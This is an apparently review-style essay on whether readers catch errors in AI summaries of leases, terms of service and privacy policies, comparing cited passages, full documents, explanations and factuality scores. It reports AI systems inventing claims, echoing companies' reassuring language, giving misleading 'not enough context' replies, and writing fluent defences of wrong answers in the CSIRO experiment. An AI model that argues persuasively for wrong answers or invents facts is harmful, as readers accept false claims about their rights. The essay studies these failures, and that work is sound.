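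People say they take more care when more is at stake. Huang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Living Contracts*, interviewed 18 people in the US who had signed a lease. Twelve said they try to read contracts for things like housing, insurance and medical care, and four said they skim them. Nobody compared these accounts with what the participants did, and the participants described conditions that make careful reading difficult. Ten said contracts tend to arrive late in the process, and seven had felt rushed or pressed to sign. People probably read leases more often than website terms, but without a summary, many tenants would still only skim the lease or not read it at all.

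### An imperfect summary compared with no reading

An AI summary with a mistake is worse than a careful reading of the contract, but it may be better than not reading. One of the British experiments allows a rough comparison of all three. The Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned 1,812 people to one of four versions of a checkout page, where they bought a T-shirt from an invented shop. One version had only a link to the terms. Another displayed the full terms in a scrollable box. The other two kept the link and added a summary of four key terms, either with icons or as questions and answers. Everyone then answered eight multiple-choice questions about the terms.

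| Checkout page | Questions answered correctly | Change from link only |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the terms | 42% | |
| Full terms in a scrollable box | 54% | +26% |
| Four key terms with icons | 57% | +34% |
| Four key terms as questions and answers | 58% | +36% |

Very few people clicked the link, so the first row shows roughly what people know about a shop's terms without reading them. They got 42% of the questions right, presumably by guessing or from experience with other shops. People scored higher with either summary than with the full terms, which they could see but may not have read carefully.

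These summaries were accurate and written by people. A rough calculation suggests how much an error would reduce the benefit. The question-and-answer summary added 1.23 correct answers out of eight. Suppose its four points contributed equally, one was false, and everyone believed it. The three true points would still add 0.92 answers. The false one would take away the 0.42 of an answer that people get right without a summary, leaving a gain of 0.5. Readers of the summary would still know more than people with only a link, but less than people with the full terms, who gained 0.92.

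Published counts for individual statements suggest far fewer than one false point in four, so by this measure an ordinary AI summary is probably much better than nothing. But a test score counts a false belief and an admission of ignorance as equally wrong, even though they can lead to different behaviour. A tenant who doesn't know the notice period will probably look it up before moving out, while one who wrongly remembers two months from the summary has no reason to look. An error on such a point can leave someone worse off than if they had read nothing.

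The right comparison also depends on who uses the summary. If one tenant in ten would have read the lease carefully, and all ten now read a summary instead, the careful reader probably loses and the other nine probably gain. A landlord who knows nobody reads the lease any more might write a harsher one, which would hurt all ten.

### Which summary formats helped

The checkout summaries worked mainly by putting a few terms where people would see them. Scores on the terms the summaries covered were 81% higher than with the link alone. Scores on the other terms didn't fall, and they rose by about 8% with the question-and-answer version.

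A later experiment, with 2,442 people and the terms of a mobile phone contract, was less encouraging. This time everyone saw the full terms on the page, and one group also saw a table of seven key points at the top. The table raised scores by 7.3% on the five questions it covered and lowered them by 6.9% on the three it didn't. The most likely explanation is that almost nobody in the T-shirt experiment read the full terms, so a summary had almost no reading to replace. People who saw the phone contract did read some of it, and the table seems to have replaced part of that reading.

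The table also made people more confident that they had understood the contract and more trusting of the company, although their overall score was 57% with the table and 56% without it. Cutting the contract from 1,440 words to 700 also raised confidence without improving comprehension. In the experiment with the price comparison site, people's confidence in their understanding had almost no relationship to their score (a correlation of 0.02), so feeling that you have understood a contract is a poor reason to stop reading it.

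Rewriting the terms of a room-sharing site with shorter words and sentences didn't improve scores overall. Scores rose by 16.9% among people with few or no school qualifications, but the researchers decided to look at this group only after seeing the main results, and the effect disappeared when they set the cutoff at a higher level of education. Worked examples of four clauses raised scores on those clauses by 9.6% but didn't significantly change scores on the others. If AI summaries of contracts help people, selecting a few important terms probably matters more than simplifying the wording.

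Expandable summaries have the weakest support. On the price comparison site, people saw seven headings and had to click on each to read the point beneath it. Their scores were 4.2% lower than those of people who saw the same points in an ordinary paragraph. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide for businesses lists this format as one that "decreased customer understanding", but the evidence is too weak to support that claim. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the figures in the technical report are compatible with anything from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 2%. Still, hiding the points showed no sign of helping, and the researchers' suggested explanation, that reading everything took seven extra clicks, is plausible. Source links beneath statements in an AI summary have the same drawback, since readers must click to see the source.

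Two other changes to the price comparison site did help. Short notes that appeared as people filled in each part of a form raised scores by 8.9%, and icons beside the key points raised them by 6.8%. But when the researchers added icons throughout a 1,900-word social media policy, scores fell by 7.7%, perhaps because the page was already crowded. None of these formats reliably has the same effect on every contract.

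### TermSight

Huang and colleagues tested AI-written summaries that readers could compare with the contract in one click. Their program, TermSight, splits a website's terms of service into short passages and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to summarise each one in a sentence of at most 12 words. The summaries are on the left of the screen and the full text is on the right. Clicking on a summary scrolls the text to the passage it summarises. Passages that favour the company are marked in red, those that favour the user in green, and neutral ones in yellow, with stronger colours for passages relevant to the reader. Readers can also click on legal phrases to see a definition and an imagined scenario.

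Twenty people in the US, none of them legal professionals, read two sets of terms for ten minutes each, one with TermSight and the other with a plain web reader that had a table of contents. The terms came from Reddit and the clothing marketplace Poshmark, with the company names changed, and contained 14 and 15 policies. Nineteen of the 20 people preferred TermSight. Participants also rated it higher on all seven questions about the experience, including how easy the reading was, how confident they felt that they had found the relevant information, and how willing they would be to read such terms.

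The tests didn't show that people understood the contracts any better with TermSight than with the plain reader. On average, they answered 2.00 of six multiple-choice questions correctly with TermSight and 2.15 with the plain reader. They recalled slightly more correct facts with TermSight (1.54 against 1.30), but the difference could easily be chance. With 20 people, the study could also have missed a real difference of half a question in either direction. Even so, neither score showed an improvement as large as the one in the ratings.

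The amount of text probably explains part of this. Participants had to imagine being a particular kind of user, and TermSight classed 172 of the 759 passages in the social media terms as relevant to that user. Reading only the summaries of those passages could take almost eight of the ten minutes. The answers to the six questions were in six of the passages, and the researchers had written the questions so that answering them fully required the original text. Someone who read only summaries for the whole session would have done badly on this test even if every summary was accurate.

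Most people looked at both the summaries and the passages behind them. Nineteen clicked on at least one summary, which showed them the passage it came from, and the average was 17 clicks in ten minutes. People open the sources of AI answers on the web far less often. It helped that the passage was on the same screen and that participants had agreed to read a contract. However, many of the clicks weren't attempts to check the summary. One participant clicked on 11 summaries because he thought there was more information behind them.

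Nine participants read at least one policy mainly in the original text, using the summaries as a supplement. One of them, who had worked with AI, said he would take the summaries as a guide but not as a guarantee. Six people said they compared the summaries with the text, mostly near the beginning, to decide how much to trust them. One who found that they matched said, "I trusted it enough for the rest of the time."

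A few early checks give little protection against rare errors, though. Before the study, Huang and colleagues checked 113 of TermSight's scenarios and found one that was false. It warned users that they might lose ownership of content they uploaded, when the terms provided only that downloading content didn't make it theirs.

The study doesn't show whether participants would have caught a false summary, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't record which summaries people believed. If nearly all the summaries were right, a reader who believed everything and a reader who checked everything would have accepted nearly the same statements. The comprehension questions don't separate these readers either, because a wrong answer could mean that someone had believed a false summary, misread a clause or never reached it. Huang and colleagues built TermSight to explore how such a tool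 might work, and the ratings and click records are useful for that, but they don't measure whether anyone's trust was justified.

### When the company writes the summary

TermSight's designers had no stake in what users thought of Reddit's terms, but many contract summaries come from the company that wrote the contract, which does have a stake.

Before building TermSight, Huang and colleagues watched another 20 people read the terms of large websites for fifteen minutes. Three of them came across a policy with the company's own summary at the top. All three used the summary as an overview, then read on and noticed that it left out important points. One complained that the company could close an account for no reason and that the summary didn't mention this. They noticed the omissions only because they read the policy, which they were paid to do.

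Marketing researcher Tari Dagogo-Jack and legal researcher Tim Samples studied how such summaries affect trust in the company. In five studies, described by the Terry College of Business, they showed people terms of use with or without short plain-language captions. They asked how well people understood the terms, how much they trusted the company and how comfortable they would be sharing personal information with it. Captions increased trust and willingness to share, and better understanding accounted for the increase in trust.

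The increase had a limit, which Dagogo-Jack explains by two effects. Providing captions at all suggests that the company is on the customer's side, since most companies don't bother. But captions also make it easier to understand what the company is asking for. If it wants to use people's data however it likes and leave them no legal recourse, a clear caption gives them a good reason to trust it less. The Behavioural Insights Team similarly found that the icon summary on the price comparison site improved comprehension and lowered trust. The researchers suggest that one of the icons, a pound sign, helped people realise that the company made money from their data.

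A fall in trust like this is a good result for the reader, because an accurate summary of a bad contract should make people trust the company less. Whether a summary increases trust in the company is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

The company would rather have the goodwill without disclosing the bad news, and it can do this without writing anything false by captioning only the mild terms. The table in the mobile phone experiment shows roughly what would happen. It was an honest attempt to list the important points, yet people learned less about the terms it left out, while becoming more confident and trusting the company more. A company that chose the points to suit itself could expect the same effects, with its worst terms among those that readers overlooked. Readers who checked each caption against its clause would find that they matched.

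Samples and Dagogo-Jack call it "privacy washing" when a company uses friendly summaries to seem trustworthy with data. Friendly wording inside the contract can also mislead. One person in the TermSight interviews read that a service used data only to improve itself, then found later in the policy that this could include targeted advertising. The reader usually can't hold the company to the friendlier version, because the contract's own text is what binds both sides. Under Reddit's terms, for example, headings are for reference only and don't affect interpretation.

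Companies also have reasons to summarise honestly. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide argues that customers who understand the terms are less likely to complain or start a dispute, and Samples hopes that clearer terms will lead people to choose companies with better ones. But people need comparable summaries to choose this way, and the guide lets each business pick its own "most important or unusual" points. The guide also describes a proposed "nutrition label" for privacy, a standard table that would remove some of that freedom by making every company fill in the same fields, such as what data it collects and whom it shares the data with. In two earlier studies, people understood privacy policies better with such a table.

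A company that uses AI to simplify its own terms still has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the instructions and decides which version to publish. Anthropic, for example, has used its own model to simplify its user terms, according to the Terry College of Business. A summary from a tool the reader picked is safer in this respect, though the company's wording of the terms can influence that summary too.

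### What people want from an AI tool for contracts

In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) studied a tool of this independent kind, their browser extension PRISMe. It uses GPT-4o to rate a website's privacy policy and shows the result as a green, yellow or red face. Users can open a list of problems, see separate ratings for topics such as data sharing, or ask questions in a chat. The participants were 22 people in two German cities who rarely or never read privacy policies. They used PRISMe for about half an hour on news, payment and bookshop websites and on others they chose themselves.

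PRISMe scored 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which 68 to 70 is typical, and all participants felt that the simpler language helped them understand the policies. Freiberger and colleagues didn't test whether it did. That is a serious gap, because in the TermSight study much better ratings came with no better understanding.

Participants suggested ways to make PRISMe more trustworthy. Six wanted links to the relevant parts of the policy. One said, "Sometimes I doubted whether the given information was from the policy itself." Six couldn't tell how the program arrived at its ratings, and others wanted the ratings to give more weight to important matters. One wanted plainer verdicts, such as "This is dangerous".

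PRISMe's faces show how a simple verdict can mislead. PRISMe scores each aspect of a policy from 1 to 5, averages the scores, and shows a green face for any average above 3. A policy with four scores of 4 and one of 1 averages 3.4, so it gets a green face even though one aspect has the lowest possible score. PRISMe would also list that aspect as a problem, and four participants were confused to see a green face next to a warning. Three people relied mostly on the faces and short overviews, and anyone who looked only at the face would miss the problem.

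The doubts about reliability had some basis. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), an earlier report on the same 22 people, found problems in 60 of the chat's 368 answers (16.3%). Twelve answers left out relevant information and another 12 repeated the policy's reassuring, marketing-like language. Asked where TikTok sends people's data, the chat answered that the company shares it mainly internally and with "trusted partners". Only five answers contained inventions. One included the claim that PayPal's anonymisation is externally audited, which the policy didn't specify.

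Most complaints that the researchers linked to particular faults were about vague, incomplete or overly positive answers. Readers can often recognise these faults without opening the policy. The invented audit is harder to recognise, because a payment company could well have such audits and the answer was specific and confidently worded. One participant suspected that some information was invented or speculative, but Freiberger and colleagues didn't measure how many of the five inventions people believed.

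After the study, they changed the chat so that it first searched the policy for relevant passages and then based its answer on them. It could also add general advice, labeled as such. They put 339 of the original questions to the new version. It answered 196, and 185 of those answers were correct and faithful to the policy. None contained invented information or marketing language. For the other 143 questions, the chat replied that the policy didn't provide enough context for a reliable answer.

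That reply can also mislead. In 56 of the 143 cases, the program was at fault because it had only part of the policy, had missed the relevant passage or would have needed to interpret the policy as a whole. A question about security measures got this reply even though the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls. A reader would reasonably conclude that the policy didn't cover the subject. With a lease, the same mistake could convince a tenant that there was no penalty for leaving early. "I couldn't find this in the lease" would be more accurate and would give the tenant a reason to look. No users tried the new version, so we don't know how people would respond to so many refusals.

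For leases, people wanted information that isn't in the contract. After the interviews, Huang, Kar and colleagues gave their 18 participants three prototypes to try, for comparing leases, reading them and keeping track of them after signing. No language model was involved, and two contract lawyers had checked the legal content. The reading prototype explained local housing law in notes beside the clauses and marked clauses that might be vague or unlawful. All 18 participants said the notes taught them about rights they hadn't known they had.

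A summary can be faithful to a contract and still mislead the reader about their rights. A lease might charge a late fee higher than the law allows. A summary could report the fee correctly, and a cited passage would confirm it, but the tenant would still be wrong to think they had to pay it. One participant, a landlord, said, "Most of your tenant protections are found in law rather than in leases." A tool that also covers the relevant law can help, but it can also make more mistakes, because housing law varies by place and changes over time.

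Timing mattered too. Several people said they saw the lease only when they were about to sign, after finding a flat and applying for it, and by then they didn't want to start again. The prototype for comparing leases showed scores and short summaries of the main clauses next to the rent, before users had chosen a flat. Sixteen of the 18 users picked the most expensive flat, at $1,500 a month, because its terms were the most favourable to tenants. They were choosing for an imaginary student, so the extra rent cost them nothing. But the choice suggests that people will act on a lease summary if they see it while they still have alternatives, so an error in the summary could lead them to choose the wrong flat.

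### Whether people would sign

None of these studies planted errors in an AI summary of a contract and measured whether readers noticed them or signed anyway. In the earlier experiments with puzzles and short analyses, people caught about half of the errors at best, although finding them didn't require an outside source. Readers of a contract summary who don't open the contract would probably catch fewer.

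A useful experiment would compare people given only the contract, only a summary, or a summary with the clauses beside it. Researchers should put some of the false statements near the end of the summary, because the TermSight readers who checked at all mostly did so at the start. They should ask participants about individual statements as well as whether they would sign. A tenant who has spent weeks looking for a flat may sign despite noticing that the summary had the notice period wrong, and another may refuse because of the rent without noticing any errors.

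## Cited passages compared with full documents and AI explanations

Suppose a tenant wants to check a lease summary that gives a notice period of two months. The summary tool could show the whole lease, the clause on notice, or an AI's explanation of why the stated period is right. Reading the whole lease takes longest. People rate both cited passages and explanations as useful, but in the most informative experiment so far, people shown passages caught about twice as many errors as people shown explanations.

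### How a system finds a passage

A system that cites passages can start by splitting the summary into claims. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) describes how a language model breaks a text into "atomic facts", each making a single claim. The sentence "the tenant must give two months' notice by email" contains two claims, one about the length of notice and one about email. If the system treats them as a single claim, a cited passage that confirms only the two months may seem to confirm the email requirement too.

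Next, the system cuts the document into passages, often paragraphs, and uses each claim as a search query. A common way to rank the passages is BM25, a formula from ordinary search engines. In its usual form, a passage's score is the sum, over the words in the claim, of

w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / M)),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, M is the average length of a passage, and k and b are constants, often about 1.2 and 0.75. The weight w is larger for words that occur in few passages:

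w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of passages in the document and n the number that contain the word.

For example, in a lease with 120 paragraphs, "tenant" might appear in 90 and have a weight of 0.29, while "notice" appears in 8 and has a weight of 2.66. Containing "notice" therefore adds about nine times as much to a paragraph's score as containing "tenant". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a paragraph of average length, a second "notice" adds 37.5% of the first one's contribution, and the total can never exceed 2.2 times that contribution, however often the word appears. The system displays the one or few paragraphs with the highest scores.

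BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a claim, whether or not they support it, so it can find passages that contradict the summary. A claim of two months' notice shares nearly all its words with a clause that requires one month, so the search finds the clause and the reader can see the difference. The search works less well when the summary and the document use different words, such as "leaving early" in the summary and "termination before expiry" in the lease. If a claim in the summary is made up, the search still returns its best matches, and the reader has to decide whether the claim has no basis or the search missed the right paragraph.

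A language model writes an AI explanation by taking a claim from the summary, along with the full document, and explaining in a paragraph why the claim is right or wrong. The reader then judges whether this paragraph makes a good case for the AI-written summary, instead of comparing the summary with the document.

### The CSIRO experiment

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the three kinds of support. They recruited 162 members of the American public online and randomly assigned 54 to each kind. Each participant judged 15 short answers about three news articles on threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

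A language model had extracted the answers, and all of them were right, so the researchers also used it to generate plausible wrong answers. They edited these to match the right ones in format and detail. On average, 30% of the answers a participant saw were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland, one wrong answer put the study in Alberta, Canada. A subtler one said that feeding the birds' predators had raised breeding success by 35%, when the article reported 130% more chicks per hen.

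A button beside each answer opened the supporting material. The PDF group got a searchable copy of the full article. The passage group got the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for that answer, and the explanation group got a paragraph written by a language model. The passage and explanation groups could not open the article.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
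| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Error detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Discrimination (derived) | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

The last three rows are a calculation from the group averages. Let a be the share of correct answers that people accepted and d the share of wrong answers that they rejected. Since 70% of the answers were correct,

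accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d).

Adding the two equations gives a = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4, and subtracting them gives d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, the detection rate d is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. If the true share of wrong answers were 28% or 32% instead of 30%, the detection rates would change by only about two percentage points.

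Irons and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and their tests are consistent with the derived figures. The explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than the passage group (a difference of 1.78 standard deviations) and the PDF group (1.18). The seven-point gap between the passage and PDF groups is much less certain than the gap of 33 points or more between the explanation group and the other two.

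Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. The groups were within five points of each other, and the gap wasn't statistically significant. On average, participants saw 4.5 wrong answers and 10.5 correct ones. The explanation group caught 1.8 of the wrong answers, and the passage group caught 3.6. But the passage group also rejected between one and two of the correct answers, while the explanation group accepted nearly all of them, so the total number of correct judgments was almost the same.

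The acceptance rates can also mislead. The PDF group accepted 71.5% of the answers, close to the 70% that were right, yet it missed about a quarter of the errors.

People given cited passages seem to have been no better than the PDF group at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 65 points in both groups. The passage group worked 28% faster and was more suspicious of both right and wrong answers. Matching the PDF group's discrimination is still a good result, because the passage group had three paragraphs to go on instead of the whole article.

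### When the extra suspicion is worth having

Rejecting correct answers matters more when errors are rare. If 1.5% of the statements in a summary were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment (the prevalence effect makes this doubtful), readers with explanations would wrongly reject about 2 statements in every hundred and wrongly accept 0.9. Readers with passages would wrongly reject about 16 and wrongly accept 0.3. Readers with explanations would therefore be right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for readers with passages.

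Passages would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong statement costs more than about 23 times as much as rejecting a correct one. It probably does for the notice period in a lease, where, by the earlier figures, finding the clause costs $2.50 and believing a wrong period costs $1,000. The explanation might be good enough where an error does little harm.

### Evidence and verdicts

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation, between automating the search for information and automating the decision. Automating the search often helps, because the person still has to weigh what the machine finds. When a machine also makes the decision, people tend to become complacent and lose track of the details they would need to notice a mistake. Retrieved passages automate only the search, while the explanations in this experiment also recommended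 a verdict.

The account is plausible, but the experiment was a hard test for explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Participants therefore often read a defense of the answer that they believed was an independent check. For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong anyway, and the researchers left these explanations in. Anyone who followed the explanations would have caught those errors, so the 41% may partly measure how often the model departed from its instructions.

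An AI that checked answers honestly would probably do less damage, and following it could be sensible if it made fewer mistakes than the reader. Still, the experiment shows that people have little protection against a fluent argument for a wrong answer. This situation is common outside the laboratory. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot why its summary of the notice clause is right gives it much the same instruction as the researchers did.

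The explanations also made people trust the AI that had produced the answers much more, although its answers were no more accurate than in the other groups. All three groups trusted their supporting material about equally (5.5 to 5.7 out of 7). People who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more answers (a correlation of 0.57), but trust in the supporting material showed no such link. People may have accepted more answers because they trusted the AI, or they may have decided the AI was good because they had accepted so many of its answers. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group, so it gave no sign that the explanation group's extra trust was misplaced.

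### Answers that draw on several parts of a document

The kind of support hardly mattered for simple answers, such as the location of the study. The differences came from lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, which the researchers call synthesised answers. On these, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the PDF and accepted far more answers than either other group. People with passages also scored somewhat lower than people with the PDF, but that could be due to chance. The researchers split the answers this way after planning the main comparison, so the result needs repeating.

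An answer that lists predators, a changing climate and lost eggs may draw on three or four parts of an article, and the three best-matching paragraphs may cover only two of the threats. The experiment used the whole answer as one search query. Splitting the answer into claims and finding a passage for each might have helped, though the reader would have had more to read.

The passage group accepted even fewer synthesised answers than the PDF group did. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages didn't settle it. This underreliance may be partly an effect of the study's design, because people with inconclusive passages couldn't check the full article and had to either accept or reject the answer. If a tool offered the full document along with the passages, readers who were unsure could check it. The tool should make that easy for questions such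 as what a tenant owes after leaving early, where the answer may combine a penalty clause, a deposit clause and a definition.

### Passages only help people who look at them

The experiment measures the effect of passages on people who open them. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's results for an article if the participant was in the passage or explanation group and opened the supporting material for fewer than four of the five answers. They also replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way or by rushing. These rules are reasonable for comparing the materials, but most readers of AI summaries would not meet them, given how rarely people open cited sources on the web. If readers opened a passage for one statement in ten and accepted everything else, an 81% detection rate would fall to about 8%.

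The rule was also looser for the PDF group, whose members only had to open each article once. Someone could have opened it, looked up one answer and guessed the other four. A few such participants would make passages look better relative to the full document than they are.

People open evidence much more often when it is close at hand and the task is to check something. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Two documents that the AI had used were behind boxes on the same screen. The results showed that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Because people in an early trial had read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, the researchers added a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim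 was true to whether to use the AI's prediction.

### Explanations alongside evidence

Many tools provide an explanation and evidence together. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 80 online workers checked claims with search results, with explanations by a language model, or with both. People worked faster with explanations than with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having both was no better than having the search results alone.

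Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and source links in a larger experiment. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with a paragraph of supporting details, with three links to web pages, or with both. The links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information.

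| | Answer alone | Explanation | Source links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |

People were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the correct ones. The differences between the columns are more informative than the values in them. Explanations made people accept more of both correct and wrong answers. Links made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good design should. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in accepted wrong answers.

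Which design produces the most right decisions depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding an explanation to links raises the share of right decisions by 6.5 points when the AI's answer is correct and lowers it by 8.7 points when the answer is wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the combination would do better overall whenever more than about 57% of the AI's answers were right. Any usable summary tool is right far more often than that. People given links alone would still accept fewer wrong answers, which matters more when a mistake has serious consequences, as with the deposit, than when it is minor, as with the colour of the front door.

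Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and participants clicked in only 26% of the cases where they had links. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Since people chose whether to click, the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who click. Even after clicking a relevant source, participants failed to reject almost two thirds of the wrong answers. A retrieved passage would at least have saved these readers from searching a whole web page for the right line.

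Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When its wrong answers came without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although people accepted fewer of the answers.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers didn't plan which explanations would contradict themselves, so other features of the questions could explain the difference. But the result resembles Friedman and colleagues' finding that many people accept a conclusion even when the reasoning before it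 supports a different one.

### Why one experiment found no harm from explanations

Warren and colleagues found that explanations made little difference to how often people used an AI's wrong verdicts on claims. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. The AI was wrong on half the claims. People used its wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of its certainty, and 35.5% with no explanation. For correct verdicts, the rates were 76.1%, 71.4% and 72.8%, in the same order. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

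This conflicts with the CSIRO result, in which people given explanations caught about half as many errors as the other groups. The most likely reason is that Warren's participants also had the evidence, and most of them read it. The explanations also quoted parts of the evidence and argued from them, so readers could check the quotations against the document. Several participants said they had spotted faults in the AI's reasoning this way. People in the CSIRO experiment had only the explanation, and in Kim's experiment the evidence was on other websites, which most people never visited.

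If this is right, an explanation does the most harm when it replaces the evidence, either because the tool leaves the evidence out or because the reader doesn't open it. Explanations can also make readers less likely to open the evidence. In Warren's experiment, 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. The short documents and the explicit instruction to evaluate the AI may have kept this from affecting people's decisions. A tenant with a forty-page lease and a convincing explanation has less reason to keep reading than the people in the experiment did.

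The two experiments also measured different things. Warren and colleagues let people choose between using the prediction and doing "more research", with no penalty for choosing research. Someone who chose research may have thought the AI was right and wanted to be careful. Including this option makes the low use of wrong predictions look more like error detection than it was, and could have hidden some of the effect of a persuasive explanation.

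People who trusted the AI more tended to say they had used its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to say they had used the evidence. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the readers who look at optional evidence will mostly be those who are already suspicious. People who are more likely to accept a false notice period, for example, would be less likely to read the clause that gives the real one.

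### Scores and colours

A tool can mark the parts of a summary that are likely to be wrong, instead of giving people more to read. Software compares each part with the source and produces a factuality score, which the tool displays as a number or a colour. Like an explanation, a score is a judgement, but it can also direct people to the evidence they most need to read.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, showed 104 employees of a technology company an AI answer about Beyoncé's film roles, above the Wikipedia paragraph it came from. About half the answer was wrong. Participants saw it first unmarked, then with factuality scores in six styles, and finally with the source attributed in two ways, by reference numbers and by highlighting the relevant parts of the source.

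All eight designs raised average trust in the AI, from 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer to between 3.21 and 3.62 with the scores. The scores did expose the errors, and some people's trust changed sensibly. The 17 participants who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted the AI less after seeing the scores, while the 87 who had already doubted the answer trusted the AI more, perhaps because it seemed able to recognise its own mistakes.

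The increase in trust from source attribution is harder to justify. Reference numbers raised trust to 3.40 and highlighting raised it to 3.23, although neither marked any part of the answer as wrong. Both also made the answer seem harder to check, with ratings for ease of checking falling from 4.29 to 3.81, and participants complained that the markings were distracting. Do and colleagues recommend these designs because they increase trust, but that is a poor reason to use them when half of the answer is wrong.

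In the CSIRO experiment, by contrast, trust was about the same with passages as with the full document. The difference may be partly because Do's participants saw every design in turn, always starting with the plain one, which encourages people to rate the later versions as improvements. They also judged the same answer throughout and never had to accept or reject anything. The scores in Do's study were written by hand to be correct, so it doesn't show what happens when a tool colours a false statement green.

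Instead of highlighting doubtful content, an AI tool could remove it or make it vaguer. Do and Geyer tested both methods with 148 people who answered questions using AI-written text. Some people saw text with the doubtful parts cut and the gaps marked. Others saw vaguer wording, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" in place of "moving to Paris in 1950". People trusted the AI more with either method than with highlighting, and thought the answers were just as good.

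The extra trust may be deserved, since cutting a false statement makes the rest more accurate. But the cut can also turn an error into an omission. A lease summary that says "some notice is required" contains no false statement, but it doesn't tell the tenant when to write to the landlord. Hiding errors also prevents readers from learning how often the tool is wrong. And the method requires knowing which parts are false, which the researchers had people label rather than software.

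Exact quotations are easier for software to check. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that answers questions using 162 documents about climate storytelling and quotes them. A program searches for each quotation in the source and scores the match. A word-for-word match scores 1.0, a match with omissions or changed wording scores between 0.4 and 1.0, and one that shares only a few keywords scores below 0.4. The assistant underlines quotations in green from 0.8 upwards, in yellow from 0.4 to 0.8, and in red below that. Clicking a quotation opens the document at the right place.

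The warnings were mostly accurate. The program marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that 79 were wrong. The model had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers didn't check the green ones in the same way, so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

Twenty-six creative professionals each spent 20 minutes with this version and 20 minutes with a plain one that had only numbered citations. Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the colours. People also held the mouse over citations or quotations more often, an average of 21.35 times each compared with 3.46. Xu and colleagues present this as a large increase in checking, but most of it came from the coloured underlines, which received 525 of the 555 hovers and did not exist in the plain version. Hovers over the numbered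 citations fell from about 90 in total to 30.

The number of source documents people opened is a better measure of checking, and it rose only from 1.77 to 2.58 per person, an increase that could be due to chance. The colours influenced where people looked. Among those who used both kinds of marking, each doubtful quotation got 3.24 hovers on average and each green one got 0.86. Focusing on the doubtful quotations is a good use of limited attention if the colours are right. But nobody recorded whether the professionals removed the invented quotations from their scripts, so the study doesn't give an error detection rate.

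One participant said that seeing a confidence score of 100% increased their trust. The score means only that the quoted words appear in the document. If a lease summary says a tenant can leave at any time and correctly quotes "the tenant may terminate this agreement", the underline will be green even if the next words are "only after the first twelve months".

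## Side-by-side views, highlighting and the placement of sources

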